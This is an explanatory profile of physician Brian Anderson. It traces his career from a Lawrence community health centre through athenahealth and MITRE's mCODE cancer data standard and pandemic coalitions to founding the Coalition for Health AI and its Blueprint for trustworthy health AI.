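# Brian Anderson: from family physician to head of the Coalition for Health AI

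## Who is Brian Anderson, and what did he do before MITRE?

Brian S. Anderson is an American physician and the president and chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit of hospitals, companies and other groups that writes voluntary guidance on AI in health care. He co-founded CHAI while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres and advises government agencies. Before that, he treated patients at a community health centre in Lawrence, Massachusetts, and worked for athenahealth, which sells medical record software. He also belongs to an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to its page *Brian Anderson*.

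Anderson's career matters to the oversight of health AI because he offered to fill a gap left by the US government. At the end of 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, did not regulate many new AI tools, including chatbots, according to POLITICO's profile of Anderson, *The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe*. Robert Califf, who then led the FDA, said it could not monitor all advanced AI tools unless its staff doubled. Anderson proposed that independent laboratories certified by CHAI test the tools. Critics, including some leading House Republicans, feared that big technology companies and hospital systems would end up vetting a market in which they compete.

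The public record of Anderson's earlier work with health software is thin. Most of it consists of short biographies on the websites of employers and other institutions, and they share whole sentences, so their agreement counts for little. The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy's page and Brown University's *Brian Anderson, MD* have nearly the same text. The OECD page introduces him as head of CHAI, then reprints a MITRE biography that still has him at MITRE. The most useful biography is *Brian Anderson*, an undated page from his time at athenahealth. It is on the website of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that sets rules for health record software. Unlike the others, it gives years.

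In the timeline below, the dates up to 2012 come from the ONC page, except the residency dates, which come only from Doximity, an online directory of doctors.

- 2000: bachelor's degree in social anthropology, Harvard College
- 2005: medical degree, Harvard Medical School
- 2006 to 2008: residency at Massachusetts General Hospital
- Before 2012: practice at Greater Lawrence Family Health Center, exact years unknown
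- 2012: joins athenahealth
- 2020 at the latest: works at MITRE, as its chief digital health physician
- 2021: Anderson and others form CHAI, a year that Conversations on Health Care's *Guardrails for Health AI* (2025) supplies
- March 2024: CHAI names him its first chief executive, as HIT Consultant (2024) reported

### Medical training and the Lawrence practice

Anderson graduated cum laude from Harvard College and took his medical degree with honors. Doximity lists him in the medical school's class of 2006, a year later than the ONC page does, and says he did a pediatrics residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The biographies confirm the hospital where he trained but give neither a specialty nor years. The Doximity entry may not be fully reliable, because it also credits him with a 1997 paper on diabetes in young adolescents, which appeared three years before he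 finished college and is almost certainly another Anderson's work.

No biography gives dates for his time in Lawrence, a former mill city north of Boston. If his residency ended in 2008 and his athenahealth job began in 2012, he practised there sometime in those four years. The health centre there treats anyone, regardless of insurance or ability to pay, according to UMass Medical School's *greater lawrence family health center*.

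In 2011, the last full year before Anderson joined athenahealth, the centre had 41,550 patients, according to the federal *UDS Summary Report* (2012). Among patients whose income was known, 89% lived at or below the poverty line. About 91% of patients with known ethnicity were Hispanic or Latino, and about 73% needed care in a language other than English. More than half had Medicaid or the related children's insurance, the public programmes for people on low incomes, and nearly 18% had no insurance. The report does not count immigrants, but the language figure suggests that many patients were immigrants.

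The usual account of Anderson's career change also begins at this practice. POLITICO reported that long hours as a family doctor for low-income immigrants inspired him to work on technology that would make caring for patients easier. The reporter was paraphrasing, some twelve years after Anderson had left for athenahealth, and the article is the only source for this motive. His biographies give no reason for the move. When the host of NIH Collaboratory's 2024 podcast *Public Private Partnerships in the Trustworthy Health AI Ecosystem* asked why he had decided to lead CHAI, Anderson began his answer with MITRE and never mentioned Lawrence. He did worry there that the country trains too few doctors and nurses to meet demand, and he wanted AI to take over work behind the scenes first, which is consistent with POLITICO's account but doesn't confirm it.

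The clinic's own numbers make the story at least plausible. The *UDS Summary Report* ranks health centres against each other after adjusting for their mix of patients and use of electronic records. Lawrence did fairly well on getting pregnant women into care early and on controlling diabetes. It ranked in the bottom quarter for asking adults whether they smoked, and only 13% of tobacco users had received advice or medication to help them quit. Doctors can miss these tasks when the waiting room is full and the patient has more urgent problems. Some of the shortfall may be poor recording rather than poor care, since unrecorded conversations don't count. A well-designed record system could help with both problems.

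### athenahealth and decision support

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software and data a clinic or hospital uses to keep its patients' diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. American doctors were adopting these systems quickly when Anderson moved into the business. *Optimizing Strategies for Clinical Decision Support* (Tcheng, Bakken and colleagues, 2017), a report for the National Academy of Medicine (NAM), cites figures showing that 87% of office-based physicians had one by 2015. Clinics used athenahealth's cloud-based version over the internet. The company counted nearly 80,000 health care providers and 80 million patients in its network, according to HIT Consultant's *athenahealth Launches athenaInsight* (2016).

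The ONC page lists Anderson as "Senior Manager, Clinical Effectiveness" and leader of the company's Network Medicine team. He handled relations with the major medical specialty societies and was responsible for all the clinical guidelines inside the EHR. He also served as a supervising clinician for the patient safety team and advised the product's designers. Later biographies give him somewhat more senior roles. In the biography printed with *10 minutes with Dr. Brian Anderson* (2021), an interview in a medical leadership journal, Hayirli and Anderson describe him as the head of an informatics department (informatics is the handling of medical data by computer). MITRE's *Brian Anderson, MD* describes him as the leader of the "Informatics and Network Medicine Division". The ONC page dates from partway through his time at the company, so he may have been promoted afterward.

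His field was clinical decision support, software that gives doctors relevant medical knowledge as they make a decision about a particular patient. Tcheng and colleagues write that it needs medical knowledge in a form that a computer can process, data about the patient, and a mechanism that combines the two. For example, a woman may be taking an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. The knowledge is a rule against ACE inhibitors in pregnancy, and the data are the prescription and that morning's positive pregnancy test in her record. The software checks the record against the rule and warns the doctor before the prescription is renewed. The doctor can still overrule the warning. Tcheng and colleagues want a system to leave the final decision with the user "rather than being opaque and acting autonomously".

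A single rule is easy to write, but specialty societies and official bodies issue hundreds of new guidelines a month, and most health care organisations had to turn them into software on their own. Tcheng and colleagues found that the tools clinicians encountered were often expensive, disruptive and unvalidated, even though a fair number of studies showed that good ones reduced errors.

Network Medicine was athenahealth's attempt to do this work once for everybody. Todd Rothenhaus, the company's chief medical officer, wrote in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare, here’s your dose of network medicine* that the company took a new guideline, worked out which patients it applied to, searched the network for them, and contacted them and their doctors. His best example is a campaign at a group of Miami health centres after a federal alert about the Zika virus, which can cause birth defects.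 The outreach began on a Wednesday evening, and by the next day more than 1,300 at-risk patients had received an alert, with free screening on offer. Rothenhaus was promoting his own product, and he doesn't report how many patients benefited. The first campaigns with medical societies covered drug safety in pregnancy and cholesterol treatment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *athenahealth partners with medical societies for new health campaigns*.

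Neither article names Anderson, but the work matches the duties on the ONC page closely enough that his team was very probably involved. The articles also don't mention AI, which casts some doubt on the best-known line in his biographies. MITRE credits him with launching "a new model of clinical decision support leveraging artificial intelligence" at athenahealth, while Brown University's version refers to "machine learning models".

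Machine learning would have been a departure from the pregnancy rule, because nobody writes down the condition in a learned model. The software searches many past records for combinations of diagnoses, drugs and test results that tended to come before some outcome, such as an emergency admission, and uses them to give each new patient a risk score. It can pick up patterns that no guideline covers. But a doctor may be unable to see why a score is high, and a model that learned from one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. CHAI would later take up both problems.

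Anderson's team may have built such an AI system, and a company with records on 80 million patients had the data to do it. But no biography names the product, gives a launch date or reports a result. The ONC page, written at the time, mentions only his "passion" for predictive analytics, and the claim about AI appears in biographies from his MITRE years onward. Rothenhaus describes matching patients to written guidelines, which doesn't require machine learning. Until a product record or former colleague confirms the AI system, the claim rests on Anderson's biographies alone.

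However the software reasons, it can only use the data it has. If the woman in the example took her pregnancy test at a hospital with a different company's EHR, and the result never reaches her own doctor's system, no warning appears. Rothenhaus complained that data was locked up in the records of competing health systems in this way. The remedy is interoperability, the ability of different record systems to exchange data and read it with the same meaning. Preserving the meaning is harder than exchanging the data, because two systems can swap files and still use different fields for the test result. HL7 (Health Level Seven) is the main body that sets standards for exchanging and interpreting health data. Its current standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire"), divides a record into standard pieces, such as a patient, a prescription or a lab result, and specifies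 how one program requests them from another.

### Federal committees and the move to MITRE

According to nearly every biography, Anderson also served on several national health IT committees "in partnership with" ONC. The ONC page lists three: an Institute of Medicine (now the NAM) committee on EHRs, a cardiology society's committee for a diabetes registry, and a working group on clinical decision support. Only the working group, which ONC shared with the NAM, has ONC in its name. It was probably the series of meetings in 2016 and 2017 that produced the ONC-funded report by Tcheng and colleagues.

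That report lists some seventy participants, including a "Brian Anderson, MD", who was a strategic account executive at Kyruus, a Boston company whose software matches patients with doctors. The name is common, and none of Anderson's biographies mentions Kyruus. But this participant is also a physician, and he attended what appear to be the same meetings listed on Anderson's ONC page, so he is probably the same man. If so, Anderson left athenahealth by 2017 and spent some time in a commercial role at another health software company.

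A Newswise profile from Anderson's MITRE years lists him as a member of ONC's Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC). Newswise is a service that puts journalists in touch with experts. The committee makes recommendations to the head of ONC and replaced two older committees, on policy and on standards, as HITAC's *Health Information Technology Advisory* explains. It also had task forces on narrower subjects, including interoperability standards. Oddly, the biographies from MITRE, Brown and Kaiser Permanente don't mention a seat on the main committee, though it would be the most impressive item on the list. He may have sat on a task force, and someone may have shortened the description. Without a membership list that names him, summaries of his career should omit the claim.

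The date of his move to MITRE is also missing. He was there by 2020, when he led a coalition of companies and health systems that responded to the pandemic. That December, Tuna Hayirli interviewed him as MITRE's chief digital health physician. If the Kyruus entry is his, he joined MITRE no earlier than 2016.

MITRE began under a Pentagon charter and now runs research and development centres for the federal government. Anderson told POLITICO that the law bars it from commercial entanglements, and its staff are often present when agencies first start to work on a policy. He had dealt with medical societies at athenahealth on behalf of a company with a product to sell, but at MITRE he could bring companies, hospitals and agencies together without a product of his own. In the NIH Collaboratory podcast, he praised MITRE for letting him work between the public and private sectors. According to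 Newswise, his work there included mCODE, a short agreed list of structured data for cancer patients' records.

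## What did he build at MITRE for cancer data?

Anderson's best-documented work at MITRE before the pandemic is mCODE, short for Minimal Common Oncology Data Elements. It lists the facts that every cancer patient's record should contain and sets rules for storing them so that any hospital's software can read them.

Only about 3% of adult cancer patients in the US join a clinical trial, according to MITRE's *mCODE*, a project description from about 2019. EHRIntelligence's *How mCODE is Driving EHR Interoperability for Cancer Research* gives a later figure of 6.3%. Trial staff record each patient's treatment and outcome on special forms. Nobody does this for most other patients, so researchers learn little from their treatment.

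Those patients do have records, but American clinics and hospitals used more than 1,500 different record products, many of them incompatible. Doctors also type much of the important information as free text. A blood count has its own field, but a shrinking tumour may be mentioned only in a sentence. "Liver mets smaller on CT" and "good partial response" can describe the same patient, and a simple search for improving patients could miss both.

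### How mCODE works

According to MITRE's *The mCODE Standard and CodeX Community*, the project began in 2017, when Jay Schnitzer, MITRE's chief technology officer, ran into a former colleague, Monica Bertagnolli, on an airplane. Bertagnolli was a cancer surgeon and a leader of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), a professional society of nearly 45,000 cancer specialists. Both wanted a learning health system, in which doctors use the experience of every patient to treat later ones better. ASCO then brought together a group of clinical experts to choose the data.

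Anderson described the work in a Harvard lecture on 12 November 2019, which David Raths covered in *To Take Advantage of FHIR, mCODE Effort Developing Common Data Model* (Healthcare Innovation, 2019). MITRE had brought together 80 physicians, including surgeons and radiation specialists, who settled on 75 key data elements. They agreed that disease status, meaning whether the cancer is getting better or worse, mattered most. Anderson said the group had tried to agree on "four or five variables" to describe it.

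In its launch announcement, ASCO (2019) sorted the elements into six groups:

- patient: age, sex and other characteristics
- disease: details of the cancer itself
- genomics: molecular characteristics
- labs and vital signs: relevant test results and measurements
- treatment: surgery, radiation, drugs and other therapies
- outcomes: current cancer status and survival

mCODE defines each element and takes its permitted answers from existing medical vocabularies. It then fits the elements into FHIR, where a "profile" is a template that lists the fields and codes one piece of a record, such as a cancer diagnosis, should have. In 2017, Keith Campbell of the Veterans Administration told Raths that FHIR without this agreement on meaning is like a skyscraper that starts on the third floor.

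*Improving Cancer Data Interoperability* (Osterman, Terry and Miller, 2020) reports that HL7 approved mCODE in a September 2019 ballot with 86.5% in favour. Version 1.0 followed on 18 March 2020, with 90 data elements in 23 profiles. The team had added a few elements in response to HL7's reviewers, which may partly explain why the total is higher than Anderson's 75. The list has since grown to roughly 100, which is still short for a disease as varied as cancer. Travis Osterman, who chairs mCODE's executive committee, told EHRIntelligence that mCODE should cover about 90% of what a project needs, and specialists can add the rest.

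Elena, an invented patient, illustrates the difference this could make. She has colon cancer that has spread to her liver. After three months of chemotherapy at Hospital A, a scan shows that her tumours have shrunk, and her oncologist types a sentence about it into the notes. Elena then moves to another city and continues treatment at Hospital B, which uses a different record system.

Without mCODE, Hospital A faxes documents or sends them as files. Her new oncologist has to find the sentence about the scan, and Hospital B's software can't use it to plot her response over time or include her in a count of patients whom this chemotherapy helped. If a researcher wants to know whether it helped her, someone has to read the notes and copy out the answer.

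With mCODE, the oncologist at Hospital A also answers a short on-screen question about whether the cancer has improved, stayed stable or got worse. The software stores the answer as a standard code, with a date. Hospital B's system requests Elena's disease status through FHIR and displays it in its own layout. When her next scan shows growth, the new oncologist can see at once how long the first treatment worked.

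This works only if both hospitals' systems support mCODE and the first oncologist answers the question. If she skips it, Hospital B receives an empty field and someone has to read the notes instead.

### The caBIG comparison

People often asked Anderson why nobody had done this before. He replied that caBIG, the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid, had been an earlier attempt. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, started it in 2004 to link cancer researchers' data and software. Anderson believed it failed partly because it tried to build a dictionary of all clinical data elements without starting from particular uses. The mCODE team would instead start with a practical task, such as filling in a trial's forms, and standardise the data that task needed.

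The official review of caBIG supports about half of this. In the National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011), a working group of scientific advisers led by Andrea Califano of Columbia University found that the programme "appears diffuse, has drifted from its core mission" (quoted in the institute's *caBIG® Program Update*, 2011). That fits Anderson's complaint that the project had no definite uses. But the advisers also counted caBIG's community-driven standards for data exchange among its successes. Shared definitions are a large part of any such standard, so the dictionary was probably not the main problem.

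Cost and labour mattered too. The Cancer Letter (2011) reported that the NCI spent more than $350 million on caBIG from 2004 to 2010, including $60 million on management. The advisers also warned, in a passage quoted by the oncology site ecancer, that cancer centres needed "dedicated local informatics resources" to make the tools useful. Raths's report of the lecture doesn't mention this burden, which mCODE would also face.

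ASCO's history is better evidence for Anderson's view. The society had worked on cancer data standards for more than 15 years with very slow progress, according to *mCODE*, MDedge's summary of the article by Osterman and colleagues. Earlier standards fitted badly into clinics' routines. Their designers had failed to test them on specific uses, and had concentrated on exchanging data while neglecting the work of entering it.

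### The argument for a learning health system

Anderson was the second of eight authors, after Bertagnolli, on the project's main policy paper, *Status Update on Data Required to Build a Learning Health System* (2020). The others included Andre Quina of MITRE and staff from ASCO and the FDA. The paper starts from the common expectation that researchers should be able to pool data from ordinary care and find out which treatments work, now that nearly every hospital has electronic records.

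They argue that current records can't support this. A learning health system needs the clinically important facts in structured fields that different systems can exchange, and the data must be good enough to support valid conclusions. Most of the content is free text in proprietary systems. Vendors built most of these systems to document care for billing, so they produce "little more than nonstandardized electronic paper", according to a passage that Crawford (2020) quotes in an article for ASCO. The solution is to change the records themselves, starting with what doctors enter when they see a patient, rather than to buy more record systems.

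Drawing valid conclusions from the data is harder than structuring it. MITRE's first pilot, an app called Compass at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, was meant to show doctors and patients how similar patients had fared on each treatment. If surgeons operate mainly on the fitter patients, surgery will look better in Compass than it really is, even if everyone fills in the fields carefully. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning treatments by chance. mCODE can supply facts for a fairer comparison, such as cancer stage, but it cannot record every reason a doctor chose one treatment over another.

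### The ICAREdata study

ICAREdata (Integrating Clinical Trials and Real-World Endpoints Data) was the most serious test of mCODE. The Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a research network that Bertagnolli led, ran it with MITRE from 2018. Trial staff normally copy information from a patient's record into a separate case report form, which is slow and costly. The study was meant to find out how much of that form could be filled in directly from the record.

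The researchers first compared the Alliance's forms with mCODE, item by item. Bertagnolli told a July 2020 meeting that mCODE lacked some of what they needed (Healthcare Innovation, *ICARE Study Gathers EHR Data for Oncology Research*, 2020). The team reported the gaps to the developers of its next version. For the live test, hospitals added a few fixed questions about disease status and treatment changes to their record systems for doctors to answer. Software then sent the answers to a research database, where the team could check them against the ordinary trial forms.

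By December 2023, the study had collected data on 35 patients in 15 trials at ten sites. In *Feasibility of structuring electronic health record data to facilitate real-world data research* (2025), George, Campbell and colleagues found that the records and the forms agreed on treatment changes 79% of the time. They agreed on disease status, the element that Anderson's physicians had ranked first, only 34% of the time.

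Most of the mismatches seem to come from missing entries rather than contradictory ones, so the 34% probably reflects less badly on mCODE's definitions than it appears to. In the 15 cases where both sources contained a disease evaluation, they agreed 87% of the time, which works out at 13 cases. With so few cases, though, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 98% by a standard calculation. George and colleagues conclude that the method is feasible, which is a fair but modest claim after five years and 35 patients.

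An attempt to extend the study to scans and side effects went badly. In *Challenges in Automating Extraction of Real-World Radiographic Images and Adverse Events*, Piantadosi, Campbell and colleagues (2025) picked four side effects from a colorectal cancer trial. High blood pressure was simple in principle, because software can search for readings of 160 over 100 or worse. Diarrhoea was harder because the records had no field for its severity, so the software would have had to infer it from signs like weight loss, changed doses and hospital admissions.

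Each hospital also needed its own database queries, which took an estimated 140 hours of IT work per site for just those four side effects. Scans were stored in separate systems outside the health record, and staff had to remove patients' personal details from them by hand. Piantadosi and colleagues judged both efforts infeasible. The reviewers of caBIG had described the same dependence on local technical staff in 2011.

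### CodeX and its uses

MITRE led the creation of CodeX to help get the published mCODE standard into hospital software. CodeX is a community under HL7 whose paying members include medical societies, hospitals, software vendors and insurers. Each project starts with a task that someone wants done and an organisation willing to champion it. Members work out which data the task requires, build and test a way to exchange it, and report any gaps in mCODE. By MITRE's count, CodeX grew from nine members in February 2020 to 50 in May 2024.

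One use of mCODE is matching patients to clinical trials. A trial might accept only patients with a certain cancer, stage and genetic mutation. If those facts are in standard fields, software can check every patient at a hospital against the criteria, and nobody has to remember that the trial exists. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm championed the trial-matching project. Another use is reporting to registries, the databases that track cancer cases and treatments. Hospital staff often re-enter these data by hand, and mCODE would let the hospital reuse what its doctors have already recorded.

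Prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment, has moved more slowly. In August 2023 CodeX's programme manager, Su Chen, said it aimed to handle at least 80% of cancer requests without a manual check, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CodeX Exec*. The team had tested the connection with made-up patient data and planned a live pilot for spring 2024. In 2026 CodeX was still working on the process, using focus groups with oncologists and administrators, according to HL7's *CodeX Accelerates Interoperability Across Oncology, Genomics and Cardiovascular Health*. The update includes no pilot results.

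### Anderson's own part

Raths described mCODE in 2019 as an effort led by Anderson. MITRE's more exact project description lists him as "Chief Clinical Lead" and Quina as principal investigator, the person in charge of the research. They also presented mCODE together at HIMSS, a large health technology conference. MITRE's later history of the project doesn't mention Anderson. It credits Schnitzer and Bertagnolli with starting the work, and two other doctors with chairing the group that chose the first data.

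These accounts are compatible. Anderson led the clinical side of MITRE's team and explained the project in public, while ASCO supplied much of the medical expertise and authority. Other people did much of the technical and later work. May Terry of MITRE co-wrote the article that documents the standard. *Cancer Informatics for Cancer Centers* (Bitterman, Gensheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop she taught on it in 2022. Steve Bratt, also of MITRE, managed CodeX before Chen.

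Anderson's involvement seems to have faded after 2020, when he was also leading a pandemic coalition. He is not an author of the paper by Piantadosi and colleagues or of ICAREdata's technical report, *Integrated electronic health record tools to access real-world data in oncology research* (Casagni, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024), though Quina is an author of both. By the time Wood wrote *Biden, MITRE Cancer Moonshots Share a Common Path*, Chen had become clinical lead of MITRE's cancer work. Anderson therefore deserves credit for helping to create mCODE and win support for it, but much less for its later spread.

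### How widely hospitals use it

Adoption started late but then grew quickly, at least among software companies. Chen said in August 2023 that a year earlier she would have said there was no real adoption. The largest vendor of American hospital record systems included the cancer standards in its November 2022 release. Osterman told EHRIntelligence around the same time as Chen's remarks that mCODE had more than 70 implementations and that more than 90% of radiation oncology record systems supported it. Chen and Osterman were promoting a project they helped run, but they were also in a good position to know how widely it was used.

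The federal government has encouraged the adoption of mCODE without requiring it. It drew on mCODE for a recommended list of cancer data called USCDI+ Cancer and for a Medicare payment programme, the Enhancing Oncology Model. In March 2024 several vendors promised to support the new data elements (Healthcare Innovation, *Health IT Vendors to Support USCDI + Cancer Data Elements*, 2024). Fox's *EHR developers adopt FHIR-based oncology standardization* lists Anderson's old employer, athenahealth, among them.

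But vendor support is a poor measure of use, because a hospital can own software that handles mCODE and leave most of the fields blank. Neither HL7 nor MITRE has published a count of the patients whose doctors routinely record their care in mCODE, the number that matters most for Anderson's original goal. In its 2026 update, HL7 describes a completed clinical trials project and new work on genetics and drug safety, and says CodeX is exploring how to adapt mCODE for Europe.

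An international project to sequence the genomes of 100,000 cancer patients created its own data dictionary, with 79 core fields and 113 optional ones. Nahal-Bose, Lichter and colleagues (2025), in *The ICGC ARGO data dictionary for standardizing global cancer clinical data*, explain that most existing data models were designed for short-term outcomes, while cancer researchers may need to follow a patient for years. Their dictionary can exchange data with mCODE. They also note that half the patient records in CancerLinQ, ASCO's own cancer database, lack data on the cancer's stage and molecular features.

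Even a well-equipped hospital can struggle to fill mCODE's fields. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Common Oncology Data Elements Genomics Pilot Project*, converted the records of about 12,000 cancer patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to mCODE. The transfer took roughly a day, but the team first had to match differently named fields and codes, with doctors' help. Some of the finished genetic profiles had the right structure but little content. Vanderbilt was an unusually favourable place to try this, because few hospitals hold genetic results in a form that software can process.

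The most stubborn obstacle, as in Elena's case, is that somebody has to enter the data. Crawford reported that when ASCO surveyed mCODE's advisory council in 2020, members named data entry and disruption to clinicians' work as key barriers. The benefits go largely to researchers and future patients, but the doctor has to answer the extra questions during the appointment. Anderson saw this problem early. One of the pilots he described at Harvard was with Nuance, a speech recognition company, to see whether its products could make the data easier to collect.

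Software that reads doctors' notes might avoid the extra questions. Anderson objected in 2019 that such software was not fully accurate, which was reasonable then but is less so now. In 2023, Bitterman and colleagues described language models as a promising way to extract cancer outcomes automatically. Hospitals would still need a common format for the extracted facts, so better language models could make mCODE more useful by automating the data entry that has held it back.

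## How did his pandemic work lead to CHAI and to the post of CEO?

Anderson helped run three pandemic coalitions in which MITRE brought competing companies and hospitals together, with Mayo Clinic as a partner each time. The coalitions gave him a method and many of the contacts he later used for CHAI. The most important was John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the hospital group's technology arm. POLITICO described Halamka as Anderson's mentor.

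### The COVID-19 Healthcare Coalition

The first coalition began in March 2020. Mayo Clinic, the consulting firm Leavitt Partners and several professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked MITRE to coordinate the private sector's response, according to MITRE's *COVID-19 Healthcare Coalition Forms to Support the U.S. Healthcare System* (2020). MITRE would pool members' data, such as how many beds and ventilators hospitals needed. The coalition's five lines of rules required members to share their plans openly and seek no advantage over each other. No money would change hands, and a verbal agreement was enough to start. Amazon, Microsoft and athenahealth, Anderson's old employer, were among the first to join. By August the coalition had more than 1,000 members, according to MITRE (2020).

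POLITICO wrote that Anderson "helmed" this coalition, which overstates his rank. Healthcare Innovation's *COVID-19 Coalition to Collaborate on Flattening the Curve* lists Halamka and Jay Schnitzer of MITRE as its co-chairs. The biography printed with *10 minutes with Dr. Brian Anderson* calls him its "Strategic Manager", so he probably ran much of the daily work under these two more senior doctors.

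In its first months, the COVID-19 Healthcare Coalition issued guidance on decontaminating N95 masks, assessed 3D-printed ones and collected 275 data sources and tools on its website. It also helped Mayo Clinic launch a national trial of convalescent plasma, which became the subject of Anderson's second coalition.

### The plasma campaign

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. In spring 2020, some hospitals wanted to transfuse it directly into COVID-19 patients, while drug companies wanted to pool it and make a concentrated antibody medicine. In MITRE's *Calling All Heroes*, Anderson said that separate efforts were starting around the country, and that he, Halamka and others saw a need to combine them.

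The result was The Fight Is In Us, a campaign to find donors within two months of their recovery, while their antibody levels were still high. It began on 26 May 2020, according to Microsoft's *Racing against time, medical researchers, life science companies and COVID-19 survivors launch* (2020). Survivors answered screening questions on a website, which directed them to one of more than 1,500 donation centres. Microsoft supplied the technology, MITRE hosted the site, and Uber offered free rides. Anderson sat on the campaign's executive steering committee. He later said that many of the partners were fierce competitors and that MITRE was the only organisation they would all trust with their data and schedules.

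The site drew more than 7 million visits and produced more than 100,000 donation referrals, according to MITRE's *Competition Takes a Back Seat in the Fight Against COVID-19*. In the same article, Anderson cited an estimate that plasma had saved 30,000 to 40,000 lives.

Later evidence makes that estimate very doubtful. *Effect of convalescent plasma transfusion on outcomes of coronavirus disease 2019*, an analysis of 26 randomised trials, concluded with high certainty that adding plasma to standard treatment did not reduce deaths. Plasma may have helped patients with weak immune systems. *COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Immunocompromised Patients* pooled eight studies of them and found a risk of death about 37% lower with plasma, but rated the evidence as low quality. Anderson and his partners had organised donors quickly and well for a treatment that did not help most patients.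 They couldn't have known this in May 2020, but a coalition's size and efficiency don't show that what it promotes works.

### The signed vaccination record

The Vaccination Credential Initiative (VCI), Anderson's third coalition, started in January 2021, when Americans were beginning to get vaccinated and had only paper cards to show for it. Its members included MITRE, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft, Oracle and the record software companies Epic and Cerner. Schiavone, in *Advancing Public Health*, a MITRE article, calls Anderson one of the lead architects of its credentials. These were SMART Health Cards, vaccination records in FHIR format with a digital signature. HL7's *SMART Health Cards and Links IG* sets out the technical rules, which work roughly like this:

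1. A pharmacy, clinic or health department creates a short record with the person's name, date of birth, vaccine and dates of the doses.
2. Its software signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only this issuer has. The signature is a string of characters that the software calculates from the key and the exact contents of the record.
3. The issuer puts the record and signature into a QR code, which the person keeps on a phone or on paper.
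4. At an airport or concert hall, an app scans the code and looks up the issuer's public key, which the issuer has posted at a standard web address. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.
5. The app checks the signature against the record. If somebody has changed even one digit of a date, the check fails.
6. The app also checks whether the venue trusts this issuer, because anyone can issue a card.
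7. Staff compare the name with the person's identity document, since the card proves who issued the record but not who is holding it.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the person had the vaccine, because a dishonest pharmacist could sign a false record. Issuers can cancel individual cards, or a whole signing key if it is stolen. VCI's launch announcement, *Broad Coalition of Health and Technology Industry Leaders Announce Vaccination Credential Initiative* (2021), promised people an "encrypted" copy of their records, which was misleading because anyone who scans a card's code can read its contents. The signature only makes changes to the card detectable.

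Anderson said in the announcement that access to the records had to cross the "digital divide", and the paper version served people without smartphones. Schiavone reports that 200 million vaccinated people in the US had access to a card, though far fewer may have used one. California, a state of about 39 million people, had counted 7 million downloads by late October 2021, according to VCI (2021). Even so, a voluntary group had agreed on a technical standard and got it into wide use within a year, much faster than mCODE spread through cancer clinics.

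### What he concluded about partnerships

Anderson drew a general lesson from this work while it was still going on, telling Hayirli in a December 2020 interview for the journal BMJ Leader that "public–private–community partnerships" could achieve profound things. He quoted former Massachusetts congressman Barney Frank's description of government as "the name we give to the things we choose to do together". He added that such partnerships partly blur the line between government and people who come together to do the right thing.

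He used Frank's line again in June 2023 to explain why technology companies would have to accept more openness about their AI. But the comparison with the pandemic is limited, because in 2020 the members broadly wanted the same thing and had agreed to take no money for it. An AI coalition would ask companies to help write guidance for products they were selling, which makes an unclear boundary between government and industry much more of a problem.

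### How CHAI began

Anderson has given two accounts of CHAI's origin. He told POLITICO that he began thinking late in the pandemic about how AI could improve disease surveillance and drug development, and asked Halamka to help gather academics and companies to write guidelines. In Healthcare Innovation's *MITRE’s Brian Anderson, M.D., Explains Coalition’s AI Blueprint* (2023), he said that many people had been asking him, Halamka and Michael Pencina of Duke University for the best way to build and use health AI. The three found more than 130 published standards and no agreement among them. Both accounts can be true, but the second better explains why CHAI chose to write shared principles.

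Its founding date varies from source to source because CHAI started in stages:

- Late 2021: Anderson, Halamka and Pencina begin meeting. Anderson said in June 2023 that they had got together "about a year and a half ago", and his later biographies give 2021 as the founding year.
- March 2022: CHAI launches publicly. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* gives the month, and CHAI's own early statements say spring.
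- December 2022: CHAI's deadline for its first recommendations. This cannot be its founding date, because it had already held workshops and published papers by that October.
- March 2024: CHAI relaunches as a nonprofit with a board and a chief executive.

In a progress statement from autumn 2022, CHAI listed only ten members: Mayo Clinic, MITRE, Google, Microsoft, the health data company Change Healthcare, and five universities or their medical centres. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, also counted as a co-founder, as later did Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and Nigam Shah of Stanford. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the first workshop, a two-day meeting on bias and fairness. Other workshops covered safety, transparency and the monitoring of tools in use. The FDA, the National Institutes of Health and ONC attended as observers.

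### The Blueprint for Trustworthy AI

CHAI posted a draft of its guidance, the Blueprint, for public comment in October 2022 and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2023, about three months late. POLITICO's statement that CHAI had published the Blueprint by the end of 2022 can only refer to the draft. The 24-page final version built on two federal frameworks, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to AI risks (Coalition for Health AI, 2023).

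Slides by Anderson, which the National Conference of State Legislatures has on its website, sort the Coalition for Health AI's principles into six groups. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The principles would mean something like this:

- usefulness: the predictions are accurate in this hospital as well as the developer's, and come early enough for staff to act on them
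- safety: the software doesn't expose patients to new dangers, such as false reassurance about someone who is getting worse
- accountability and transparency: the hospital knows how the developer built and tested it, and who is responsible when it fails
- explainability: a doctor can find out why it flagged a particular patient
- fairness: it doesn't miss more cases in one ethnic group than in another
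- privacy and security: it protects patients' records and withstands attacks

The hospital would also have to keep checking the software after installing it, because patients and treatments change and a model's accuracy can decline. One slide is titled "All Models are Local". Anderson said patients should eventually be able to ask, "is this model appropriate to use on me?", and get an answer in plain language.

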